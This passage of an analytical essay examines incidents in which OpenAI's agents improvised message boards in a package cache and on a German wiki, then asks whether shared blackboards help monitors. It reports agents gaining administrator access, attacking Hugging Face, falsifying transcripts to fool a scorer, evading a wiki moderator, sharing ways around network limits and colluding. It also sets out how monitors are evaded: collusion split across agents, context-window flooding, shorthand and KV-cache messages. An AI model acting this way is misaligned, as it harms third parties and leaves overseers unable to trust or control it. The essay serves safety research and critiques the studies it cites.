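They also examined the other 18.8 million entries with an OpenAI researcher and found no sign of deliberate messages. But they estimate that less than 5 percent of these entries came from ordinary use of the repository and that most of the rest came from attempts to cheat.

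The copy shows what the agents posted, but not why they posted it or who read it. The posts were also hard to follow. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE" was a phase of some large project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Other agents often understood such messages at once, perhaps because they ran on the same model and had similar tasks.

For the rest, the investigators needed transcripts with the agents' reasoning. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three of those. OpenAI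 searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the agents' activity.

OpenAI then ran a simpler search for the name of the cache directory followed by "zz" in all ExploitGym transcripts of the two models involved from 7 to 13 July. This found 1,196 transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300 with the earlier ones. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

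The investigators drew another 100 messages, leaving out pieces of files, and got a much better result:

| What they found | Messages |
|---|---|
| The agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| The agent, or the agent whose script sent the message, but not the action | 6 |
| No agent | 1 |

Their more detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so they may have counted one message twice. Most of the six came from gaps in the transcripts. Some transcripts end too early, and when a sandbox reset, the latest part of the agent's record disappeared along with its memory of that period. One agent saw messages on the board that it had written but didn't remember sending.

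Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board, and that the data captured a bit over 90 percent of it. The second figure is lower because some of these agents' transcripts have gaps.

Both estimates are reasonable, but 100 messages is a small sample. If missing agents had written 5 percent of the messages, a sample of this size would have about a 4 percent chance of containing at most one of theirs. The 93 successes are compatible with a true share between 86 and 97 percent. These results are consistent with a separate estimate that resets had erased 3 to 4 percent of the agents' activity.

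The test also covers only agents that posted, because it used a sample of messages. The text search should have found agents that only read the board if the directory's name appeared in their transcripts, but nobody measured how many the search missed.

The investigators also built a partial read log from the transcripts. From each stretch of each transcript, a model picked out the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important it read and responded to. Matching the two lists linked many messages to both their writers and their readers. The log contained about 110,000 seemingly separate messages, well above the number on the board. Some were duplicates, and many were probably messages that agents had tried and failed to post. The log shows how ideas spread, but it doesn't list every agent that received a given entry.

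### Limits of the reconstruction

The transcripts had approximate start and end times, but no times for single actions. Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent had learned the actual time, for instance from a web server, and estimated the times in between. They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the others. The median error was 12 seconds and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst error was about nine hours. The test was also easier than the real task, because known times tend to come in clusters. Based on the estimated times, three agents seem to have falsified their transcripts before the agent that made the technique popular did, but the investigators can't rule out that those times are wrong.

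The agents had other channels. A board in another part of Artifactory began five hours before the main one, and some agents exchanged files through outside services or Hugging Face itself. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95 percent of the unauthorised communication within Artifactory, which the investigators found plausible but didn't check carefully. They had a model search all the transcripts for other channels, but it missed one that turned up only in a separate search for agents that tried to delete messages.

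No agent seems to have succeeded in deleting a message, but agents gained control of the machines that ran Artifactory by 19 July, one day before OpenAI copied the cache. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the board but can't rule it out.

Agents altered at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, which contain passages where the recorded command or result isn't the real one. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. If agents had gone further, the investigators would expect to have seen some intermediate cases, but a successful falsification might leave no trace. An earlier search for deception had missed even the obvious tests.

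The agents apparently didn't falsify their reasoning. They wanted to fool the imagined scorer but seem to have assumed that it would look only at their actions, so their transcripts contain frank discussions of how to deceive it. The investigators might not have found the false passages as easily if the agents had hidden their plans as well.

Most transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered some of the attackers. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. It once left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and once invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

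The model reviewing the transcripts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The first model to review this didn't make clear that it was deceptive. A second review suggested the first may have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch the model lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

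This affects some findings more than others. A reader can confirm from the transcript that a particular agent wrote a particular message. Two other findings depend on a model noticing and reporting relevant behavior across some 1,300 transcripts: that agents very rarely tried to avoid detection by humans, and that only three to six agents considered alerting a human and none did.

### What OpenAI was not monitoring

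OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' reasoning. But OpenAI says in its report that it had used them mainly on agents that did internal coding work, and less on research such as training and tests. The people in charge depended largely on ordinary security tools, which react to unusual network traffic or logins. These tools did produce warnings:

| Date | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
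|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission | The report describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, and staff traced it to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Artifactory failed under the agents' traffic, and staff found that agents had gained administrator access | It rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July |
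| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | It contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity | It stopped the tests and connected them to the break-in on 20 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. On 27 June, some staff knew that agents were using a message board. But the leaders responsible for incident detection and response weren't aware of the board or its importance when testing resumed, a problem that better records wouldn't have fixed.

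OpenAI claims that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, and it doesn't report how many false alarms the monitor raises. Someone did receive the June alert, but let the test continue. OpenAI has since changed its procedure too, and staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

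### Where the idea came from

The July board replaced an older one. On 12 May, during training, an agent needed a file it couldn't get and guessed that another agent might have it. It left a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From the next day on, other agents found such notes and added their own. When OpenAI rebuilt the server on 6 July, the new one didn't have the notes. Two days later, agents were using directory names instead of files for their notes.

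OpenAI traces this behaviour to training. It trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes that they kept the habit when the tool wasn't available. An agent might write a note for its own use or to test a system, and another agent that found the note would infer that other agents were present. When this helped with a task, training rewarded it. Over one of the training runs behind the internal research model, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, increased sharply.

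If this explanation is right, deleting a board doesn't remove the behaviour, because the model has learned to look for places to leave messages. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had been improvising several kinds of boards since at least May. Agents from other companies have reportedly done the same.

### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI invited the investigators, chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with them. It could remove any non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues included more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in a private version, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. They couldn't search the company's systems themselves or run the internal research model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

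The investigation's scope excluded several important questions, including how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked and whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps from the preceding ten days.

The investigators themselves raise the most serious reservation. They knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and they say this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. Readers can't tell which decisions they would have made differently. The investigators stand by their conclusions and praise OpenAI for sharing more data whenever they found a gap. Without those extra visits, they would have published an analysis of less than a third of the activity.

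They also hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it wasn't part of their task. The two accounts disagree in places:

- OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues think that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.
- OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered passages in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if these are different records, but neither report explains this.

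Wijk and colleagues have the stronger case about the agents' motive. They quote agents that wanted details of the scoring and were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so a solution would have been no use to them.

Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, published the same day as both reports, that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything. Nine days later, outsiders revealed that another group of OpenAI's agents had used a public wiki as a message board, mostly in the weeks before 26 June, and neither report had mentioned this.

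### The wiki posts

The outsiders, who call themselves the Nightingale Collective, found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on public websites. Around 17,000 were on DSEwiki, a site for German-speaking software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*.

The agents seem to have had a timed research task. Each agent received a question and perhaps a quarter of an hour to answer it. After a break, it received follow-up questions, some with only about a minute each. Many agents had the same questions at different times, so one that had finished could tell others which questions to expect. The agents were supposed to read the web but not write to it, but they found a way to do so. Fortune (2026) reports that they also exchanged tips on cheating, hacking and hiding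 their behaviour from human monitors.

According to a summary by the programmer Simon Willison, agents made test edits on another wiki on 11 May and began posting lists of links on DSEwiki on 24 May. Activity jumped on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the next week. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July.

A human moderator had noticed the posts on 2 June and treated them as spam. Business Today (2026) reports that he spent at least a few minutes every evening for six weeks deleting pages one by one. On 19 June, an agent noticed that he was working through them in alphabetical order, and agents began making backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ". The moderator could read every word on the site and quickly saw that something was wrong, but he could not find out whose agents they were or stop them at the source.

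The researchers could restore most of what he had deleted, because DSEwiki keeps old versions of its pages. It saves all edits above 64 characters, with the time and a network address. The researchers therefore had a fairly complete, public write log, but they had no record of the agents' reasoning.

This made it harder to establish who was responsible. The agents had used more than 3,700 names of their own choosing, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". The names don't show how many agents there were, because one agent may use several. The dates in them were also misleading, because each agent had apparently received a different, random current date.

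The researchers therefore looked for evidence that the agents hadn't written themselves. About 98.5 percent of the edits came from addresses of Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI and many other companies use. The tool that ChatGPT uses to fetch web pages often requested the same page minutes after an edit, which was a more specific clue. On 21 June, the day before the posts stopped, visitors whose browsing looked human began to arrive from addresses registered to OpenAI.

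These clues make a strong case that the agents were OpenAI's, and the scale suggests that the company was running them internally. The researchers don't know whether the task was part of training or of a test. They infer from the visits that OpenAI stopped the agents, but nobody outside the company can see the decision. The edit history shows that one agent posted a way around its network restrictions and that another replied 14 minutes later that it had worked, but it doesn't show whether it really did.

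### OpenAI's response and later finds

The day after the researchers published their report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed what it now calls the "wiki incident", SiliconANGLE reports. The acknowledgement largely settled the question of origin but added little about what the agents had been doing or why. OpenAI also promised to publish rules within weeks for reporting misaligned behaviour. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, according to Fortune.

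Other people then began searching for similar posts. On 9 September, Fortune (2026) reported several more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had posted messages and shared data. A day later, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported likely agent activity on at least 14 sites, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class. Most had only a handful of posts, and independent researchers hadn't confirmed many of them. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

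### What each set of records could settle

The two investigations had almost opposite strengths:

| Question | Package cache | Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents post? | Nearly everything on the main board, less from other channels | Nearly everything on DSEwiki, apart from very short edits |
| Which agent wrote a message? | Investigators could usually find the action in a transcript | Only a self-chosen name and a network address |
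| Who read it? | Many of the important reads, from transcripts | Requests for pages, but not the agent behind each request |
| Why did the agents do it? | Their reasoning, mostly as another model selected it | Only what they told each other |
| Who ran the agents? | OpenAI, from its own records | OpenAI, from indirect evidence and then its own statement |
| Can outsiders check the findings? | Only against what OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish | Yes, with the public edit history |

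Both groups of agents used names beginning with "zz" or "ZZZ", but for different reasons. The wiki agents wanted the moderator to reach their pages last, as they explained in a public post. The cache agents wanted to put their messages at the top of a list, which the investigators had to learn from the transcripts. The agent that started the cache board may have got the idea from a folder that happened to be called "zzhacked". Someone who had only the two lists of names, without the agents' reasoning, might conclude that the cache agents had copied the habit from the wiki.

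Transcripts also let researchers connect an agent's words with its actions. Wijk and colleagues could check whether an agent that announced a success had in fact succeeded, at least where nobody had falsified the record. On the wiki, the public evidence would look the same whether an agent had copied another's answer or read it and ignored it.

Investigators have less evidence about most of the newly found sites than about DSEwiki. Axios reports that volunteers can read the posts but usually can't tell who ran the agents. An AI company could quickly check its own involvement by searching its transcripts for the sites' addresses, much as OpenAI searched for the name of the cache. That would work only for agents whose transcripts the company had kept, and the volunteers would have to trust the result it reported.

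## Does a shared blackboard make agents easier to monitor?

The posts on the wiki and in the package cache left questions that investigators could answer only from other records, or not at all. But nobody had designed those boards for communication. A board that a system's designers provide, log and control should do better. The argument that it makes agents easier to monitor has five premises:

1. The agents communicate only through the board.
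2. The board's software records everything that happens on it.
3. A monitor can understand the entries.
4. The entries reflect what the agents do and why.
5. The monitor is fast enough to stop a harmful action.

If all five hold, a monitor that reads the board can find out what the agents are doing and step in before they cause harm.

Whether a blackboard makes monitoring easier also depends on what it is compared with. If ten agents send each other direct messages in pairs, there are 45 channels. If one of the ten instead acts as coordinator, giving tasks to the others and collecting their results, and the others have no contact among themselves, there are only nine channels, all of which end in the coordinator's transcript. A monitor then has one place to look, just as with a blackboard.

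### Terrarium's boards and attacks

Terrarium provides the strongest support for the first two premises. Nakamura and colleagues built it as a test environment, so they wanted to control the agents' communication as well as read it. Agents use one tool to post to the board and another to read it. The researchers can change which agents share a board, which model runs each agent or which tools it has, without changing anything else.

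A factor graph determines which agents share a board. It contains the agents' decisions and the factors, which are the separate parts of the group's score. A line connects each factor to every decision that affects it. In one Terrarium task, agents choose outfits. If Alice's and Bob's colours should match, one factor depends on both choices, so their agents need a board in common. Alice's and Carol's agents don't need one if no factor depends on both their choices. In another task, eight homes share a limited supply of sustainable power. A single factor depends on all eight schedules, which is a reason to put all eight agents on the same board.

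The graph is useful to a monitor because it shows which agents have a reason to talk to each other. But splitting the conversation across several boards brings back part of the problem the shared board was supposed to solve. If ten agents had a separate board for every pair, there would be 45 boards, and none of them would show the full text of a plan that involved several pairs.

Nakamura and colleagues tested three kinds of attack on ten GPT-4.1-mini agents that were scheduling meetings. In the first, an agent had private information from another agent and instructions not to reveal it. A third agent asked for the information and got it, with 100 percent accuracy according to a language-model judge. In the second, the attacker filled the agents' context windows until the model's provider returned an error. This worked in all 30 runs and cost only a fraction of what the scheduling did.

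The third kind was meant to make the timetable worse for the group. The score here is the normalised joint utility, where 0 is the worst possible timetable and 100 the best:

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| No attack | 81.8 ± 9.0 |
| One hostile agent in the group | 81.7 ± 9.6 |
| Outsider poisons messages once | 80.8 ± 7.8 |
| Outsider poisons messages twice | 80.6 ± 8.9 |
| Outsider poisons messages three times | 79.1 ± 5.4 |

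In Nakamura and colleagues' experiment, the hostile agent lowered the score by 0.1 points, while scores varied by about nine points between runs. This doesn't support their claim that a single adversarial agent is enough to misalign the entire system. Later in the paper, they acknowledge that the reductions were not significant and that the impact of these attacks was fairly weak. A hostile agent might have changed some individual meetings without lowering the total, but we can't tell from the published scores.

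The experiments also had no monitor, and Nakamura and colleagues didn't repeat the attacks with direct messages or a coordinator. The experiments show that a central board makes attacks convenient to set up and study, but not whether somebody watching the board would have noticed them in time. The overflow attack could also work against a monitor that runs on a language model, because an attacker could fill the monitor's context window in the same way.

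### Communication outside the board

Terrarium's agents run in a closed simulation with only the tools the researchers provide, so the first premise is close to true there. It is harder to satisfy when agents do ordinary work. In *ORBIT*, a framework for testing attacks and defences in groups of agents, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) had coding agents work on the same repository. In one test, they gave two of the agents a secret joint task and told them to communicate about it only through code comments and README files. Designers can't close this channel, because the agents need the repository to do their jobs.

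They can treat the repository as a second board, though, and log it too. They can also give each agent its own sandbox and remove the tools it doesn't need. A good official board may also make agents less likely to improvise their own, if OpenAI is right that its agents did so partly because they lacked their usual collaboration tool. This is plausible for agents that only need help with a task, but an agent trying to hide something from the monitor would still have a reason to use another channel.

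Direct messages have the same weakness. A coordinator is slightly better in principle, because agents that only receive a task and return a result don't need common storage, so a designer can put them on separate machines with no direct connection. A blackboard is itself common storage, and the agents using it usually share files or services as well. The coordinator can still pass on a hidden message without recognising it, but the message will be in its transcript.

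### What the software records

Every entry passes through the board's software, which can log it before any other agent reads it. The second premise can therefore be met, apart from the gaps that affect any log. But the software that delivers direct messages can log them just as easily, and the harness around a coordinator can do the same.

Direct messages make it easier to track who received what. Each one names its recipient, so a delivery log is enough, whereas most blackboards need a separate read log.

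A shared blackboard gives a monitor a single sequence of entries to read. Suppose the venue agent tells the catering agent that Hall A is closed, and a minute later the scheduling agent tells the speaker's agent that Hall A is booked. If these are direct messages, a monitor has to merge two channels by timestamp to see the conflict, whereas a blackboard already has both entries in order.

### Shorthand

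Liu (2026) points out in *Beyond tokens*, a survey of alternatives to text, that because most agents write to each other in ordinary language, their messages also serve as an audit log and a debugging aid. This is the best support for the third premise. A person, a program or another model can read the messages without special equipment.

However, agents that share a task and a history can write in shorthand that omits most of what an outsider would need to understand it, as the investigators of the package cache found with "PHASEONE".

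*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a study of collusion that uses Terrarium's boards, gave pairs of agents a private channel and had GPT-5.4 rate their messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short, direct messages, and its rating was no higher than without the channel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote longer messages, was more willing to coordinate, and got a higher rating. Gemini's agents may not have been colluding, or their messages may have been too short for the judge to detect it. The study doesn't establish which features of a message the judge misses. Its tasks also leave out long-term memory, so they can't show whether agents develop a private vocabulary over weeks of working together.

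One remedy is to restrict what agents may write. *Beyond Text-Passing* argues that free text makes groups of agents harder to audit, and proposes shared data with fixed types, rules that the data must always satisfy, and an explicit graph of dependencies. It does not test this design with experiments. PatchBoard's kernel already enforces fixed types, but agents could still use shorthand in any field for a written note.

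Designers could also test whether an outsider can understand the entries by giving a separate model only the board and asking it to predict what each agent will do next. If the agents act correctly on entries that the outside model can't interpret, the entries rely on something that isn't written on the board. The board may do slightly better than direct messages on this test, because its entries have to be useful to agents that missed earlier exchanges. A coordinator's instructions also have to be explicit when the agent receiving them starts with an empty context window.

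### Messages in internal states

Shorthand is at least text. Some newer systems let agents share parts of a model's internal state instead.

A language model processes text in many layers, and each layer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it uses the key to compute how relevant the earlier token is, and the value contains the information that is passed on. The model stores these vectors in a key-value (KV) cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

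When agents communicate in text, the receiver gets only the words and has to build its own cache from them. In LatentMAS, a system that *KVMARK* (2026) describes, the software gives the receiver the sender's whole cache. The receiver then continues as if it had done the sender's processing itself. This requires both agents to use the same kind of model, or a trained converter between them.

Liu gives two main reasons for agents to share internal states instead of text. First, text takes more computation, because the sender must generate a message one token at a time and the receiver must process it again. Second, text loses information. A token chosen from a typical vocabulary carries at most 15 to 17 bits, while Liu puts the raw capacity of one internal vector at more than 40,000 bits. The vector can reflect which other words the model considered and how uncertain it was. But the comparison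 favors internal states, because a message has many tokens and because it sets the information in a single token against the storage capacity of a vector, much of which the receiver may never use.

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested what such a cache transmits. They gave the sender four facts made of invented words, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The receiver got only the sender's cache and a four-choice question about the facts. With Qwen3-8B, the receiver answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. When the sender's facts were unrelated to the question, the receiver got 23 to 25 percent right, no better than guessing. When the receiver instead got the cache from a different question, about 64 percent of its answers matched that other question's facts.

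So an agent can pass private facts to another agent in a form that leaves no readable message. Suppose the venue agent posts its cache on the conference board. Even if the log were complete, signed and tamper-evident, a monitor would find only a long list of numbers instead of a sentence about the projector. *KVMARK* proposes a watermark to detect whether a cache has been altered between agents, but this doesn't reveal what the cache contains. *LCGuard* (2026) adds that the usual safety checks look at text output and tool actions, so they don't limit what agents transmit through caches. It proposes filtering sensitive information out of a cache before an agent shares it, which could protect secrets but wouldn't give the monitor anything to read.

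Liu reports that the field is settling on text where people need oversight, such as in final answers, and internal states for the steps in between. This is of limited help in monitoring a blackboard, because the blackboard contains those intermediate steps, and they are the reason for monitoring it.

Designers may not have to give up much by staying with text. Cheng and colleagues found that it hardly mattered whether the cache came from the right question on standard tests of mathematics, science and medicine, where the receiver could solve the problem alone. For the Qwen3 models, using a cache from the wrong question made a difference of less than 2.8 percentage points, the gain over text reported for LatentMAS. In one case, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, while using a cache from the wrong question lowered it by only 0.4. Much of the apparent benefit therefore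 came from having any normal cache, rather than from the sender's thoughts. However, the study didn't compare caches with text messages directly, and the cache clearly delivered the sender's information when the receiver needed it.

Outsiders can't see whether a company's agents communicate like this unless the company tells them. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to do three things:

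- They should regularly report, with outside verification, how far their models could reason or communicate without readable text. Ideally the reports would include whether agents exchange internal states, receive parts of each other's KV caches, or store shared memories in this form.
- They should publish their evidence on how easy the models are to monitor, and let outside experts check the unredacted results and run their own experiments, for instance every six months.
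- They should publish a policy on which designs they consider risky, what tests such a design has to pass, and how they weigh performance against monitorability.

The proposal covers general-purpose internal models, including research prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. The verifiers might not need to see the design itself, because interviews with employees and a way for employees to report false statements could be enough.

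Redwood Research, following Google DeepMind, suggests opaque serial depth as a common measure. This is roughly the longest sequence of computing steps a model can take without putting anything into readable form. It works less well for communication than for reasoning because, as Redwood notes, agents could share parts of a cache in worrying ways while the depth hardly increases. Redwood's sketch of possible stress tests also concentrates on single models' reasoning and actions, so somebody would still have to design tests for communication between agents.

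Internal states are equally unreadable whether agents share them on a blackboard, in direct messages or through a coordinator's instructions, so arranging the agents differently doesn't help. A blackboard shared by several companies is safer in this one respect, because their agents usually run on different models and text is the simplest format they have in common.

### Messages and actions

A practical argument supports the fourth premise. Agents that cooperate through a board depend on each other's entries, so false or incomplete entries tend to spoil the group's work. An agent that announces it will book Hall A and then books Hall B disrupts the other agents' work and its own.

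Colosseum tests what happens when some agents may have a different aim from the rest. The agents discuss a joint task, such as dividing up a software team's work, and then each agent acts. In the main experiment, two agents also had a private channel. Nakamura and colleagues compared the results with a version in which all agents used one public channel.

They measured the actions and the messages separately. For the actions, they calculated how much reward each agent had missed, compared with the best choice it could have made while the others' choices stayed the same. The pair's advantage is the other agents' average loss minus the pair's own. If the others missed three points on average and the pair missed one, the advantage is two. For the messages, they used the judge's rating from 0 to 5. Converted from percentages, the results for 19 models were:

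| Result compared with the public channel | No instruction to collude | Instruction to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Pair's advantage increased at all | 11 models | 15 models |
| Collusion rating rose by at least 1 | 2 models | 15 models |

Nakamura and colleagues interpret the first column as hidden collusion, in which the pair gains something but its messages look innocent. The count of 11 is weak evidence for this. If the private channel had no effect, each model would have about an even chance of ending up slightly above zero, and 11 or more out of 19 would do so about one time in three. Two agents with an extra channel can also coordinate better without bad intentions, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of the added capacity to communicate.

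The second column is stronger evidence, since 15 or more would happen by chance only about once in a hundred times. But even there, models with higher ratings didn't tend to have larger advantages. The correlation across models was −0.14, or −0.24 without the instruction. Some agents planned in their messages to collude but then often chose actions that weren't collusive, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". A monitor that reads only the messages can therefore flag agents that do no harm and miss others that do.

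How much agents gain from collusion is also uncertain. Hagag and colleagues used the same kind of software-team task and told some agents to favour their own coalition. The coalitions gained no measurable advantage with any model tested. This result doesn't directly contradict Colosseum, because the coalitions were larger and advantage was measured differently. But it is a reason not to treat Colosseum's counts as a general rate.

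Entries can also mislead when only a few agents are dishonest. In another Colosseum experiment, several agents repeated the same false claim about a colleague, for example that a trip made him unavailable all week. The other agents' belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents repeating it. This happened in most of the network shapes tested, which ranged from one where every agent could reach every other to a star around a single agent. The false claims harmed the overall timetable less than they distorted the agents' beliefs. On a board, such repeated entries can look like independent confirmation unless the log shows that none of the agents posting them had checked the claim.

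Monitors can compare agents' entries with their actions. In Colosseum, auditing the private channel and verifying claims both reduced collusion significantly. A board helps with verification because it can hold the facts that agents and monitors need to check a claim. For example, if the calendar is on the board, agents can check it instead of relying on another agent's claim about a trip. Colosseum's measure of advantage is harder to apply outside the laboratory because it requires a known score for every possible action and a list of the suspected colluders.

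A coordinator makes part of the monitoring simpler, because its instructions show what it assigned each agent to do. But losing control of a coordinator is also more dangerous than losing control of an ordinary agent. In Colosseum's hospital task, one agent distributes supplies to all the departments. Coalitions that included this agent achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of ordinary departments, which had fewer useful actions available. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that such powerful agents need closer monitoring. The software behind a blackboard has no aims of its own, which is an advantage over a coordinator that controls what information the other agents receive.

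None of these checks shows whether an agent acted against the group on purpose or by mistake, so a monitor still needs the transcripts to determine that.

### Monitors that act in time

Monitors can work fast enough to block an action, at least in some tests. Hagag and colleagues gave several agents different bugs to fix in one repository. One agent also had secret instructions to add a security hole, for instance by passing a user's text to the system's command line without checking it. A small model, GPT-5 Nano, gave each message and tool call a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and the software blocked anything that scored 0.5 or more.

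One version of the monitor saw only the newest message or action. Another, the guardian, also saw everything that the same agent had done before. These are the shares of 50 tasks in which the attack succeeded:

| Monitor | One hostile agent | Two colluding agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% |
| Sees one message or action | 12% | 30% |
| Sees the agent's history | 12% | 34% |

Both versions worked well against a single hostile agent, and the history added nothing. Neither helped measurably against two colluding agents, although a test of this size could miss an effect of about 14 percentage points. In one of the colluding tasks, the first agent moves file-opening code into a separate function, leaves out the check on which files are allowed, and adds a comment saying that the caller does the check. The second agent then calls the function without checking. Each step looks like normal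 programming, and only the combination lets an outsider read files that should be off limits.

The guardian couldn't detect this combination because it followed only one agent's history. This limitation is the best argument for monitoring a shared board. A monitor that reads both agents' contributions in order might detect that each leaves the check to the other. If the agents used direct messages, the monitor would first have to combine the separate conversations. But Hagag and colleagues didn't test a monitor that covers the whole group, so it is unknown how often one would detect such a pair.

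A wider view also takes more reading. Suppose ten agents take 100 actions each, every action is 200 tokens long, and the monitor makes a fresh judgement each time:

| What the monitor reads before each judgement | Total reading |
|---|---|
| The newest action | 0.2 million tokens |
| The agent's history so far | 10.1 million tokens |
| The whole group's history so far | 100.1 million tokens |

The monitor can avoid much of this work by reusing its cache of earlier text or by keeping a summary, but a summary may omit the one comment that mattered. The full history is 200,000 tokens long by the end, and a hostile agent could deliberately make it much longer.

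Even the narrow monitor was sometimes too slow. In a separate set of runs with more capable models, waiting for its judgements used up so much of the time limit that the agents got only about 40 percent of their turns. Hagag and colleagues excluded those results. The monitor also blocked at least one harmless action in 28 percent of the tasks without an attack. The agents usually found another way, and the number of bugs they fixed didn't clearly drop. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduced the false blocks from 27 to 3, but the single hostile agent then succeeded in 30 percent of tasks instead of 12 percent. These results probably overstate how well the monitors work, because the attacks followed fixed templates and didn't adapt to being blocked.

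Hagag and colleagues did compare different arrangements of agents, but without a monitor. They gave groups 100 harmful tasks to carry out in a web browser, such as persuading somebody to reveal a social security number, and counted how many succeeded:

| Model | Single agent | Coordinator | Equal peers | Coordinator with shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 3% | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 5% | 3% | 0% |
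| Qwen3-235B | 17% | 36% | 22% | 34% |

For Qwen, moving from a single agent to a coordinator doubled the rate, and adding a shared memory changed little. For the other two models, the differences are too small to mean much. So the choice of model had a larger effect than the shared memory on how much there was for a monitor to catch. The test doesn't show whether a monitor would have caught a larger share of it under one arrangement than another.

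The case for the board's advantage in speed therefore rests on its design rather than on measurements. The board's software can hold back a new entry until the monitor has checked it, so no other agent acts on it before then. One check then covers every agent that reads the entry, whereas an agent that sends the same text to nine others produces nine messages that the monitor must check or recognize as copies. A coordinator also gives the monitor a single place to check, but the whole group waits while the monitor examines the coordinator's instructions.

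Holding back an agent's entries from the board doesn't stop that agent from acting. If the venue agent decides to cancel the hall, it can send the email without posting anything. The monitor has to block that action where the harness carries out tool calls, whether the agents use a board, direct messages or a coordinator.
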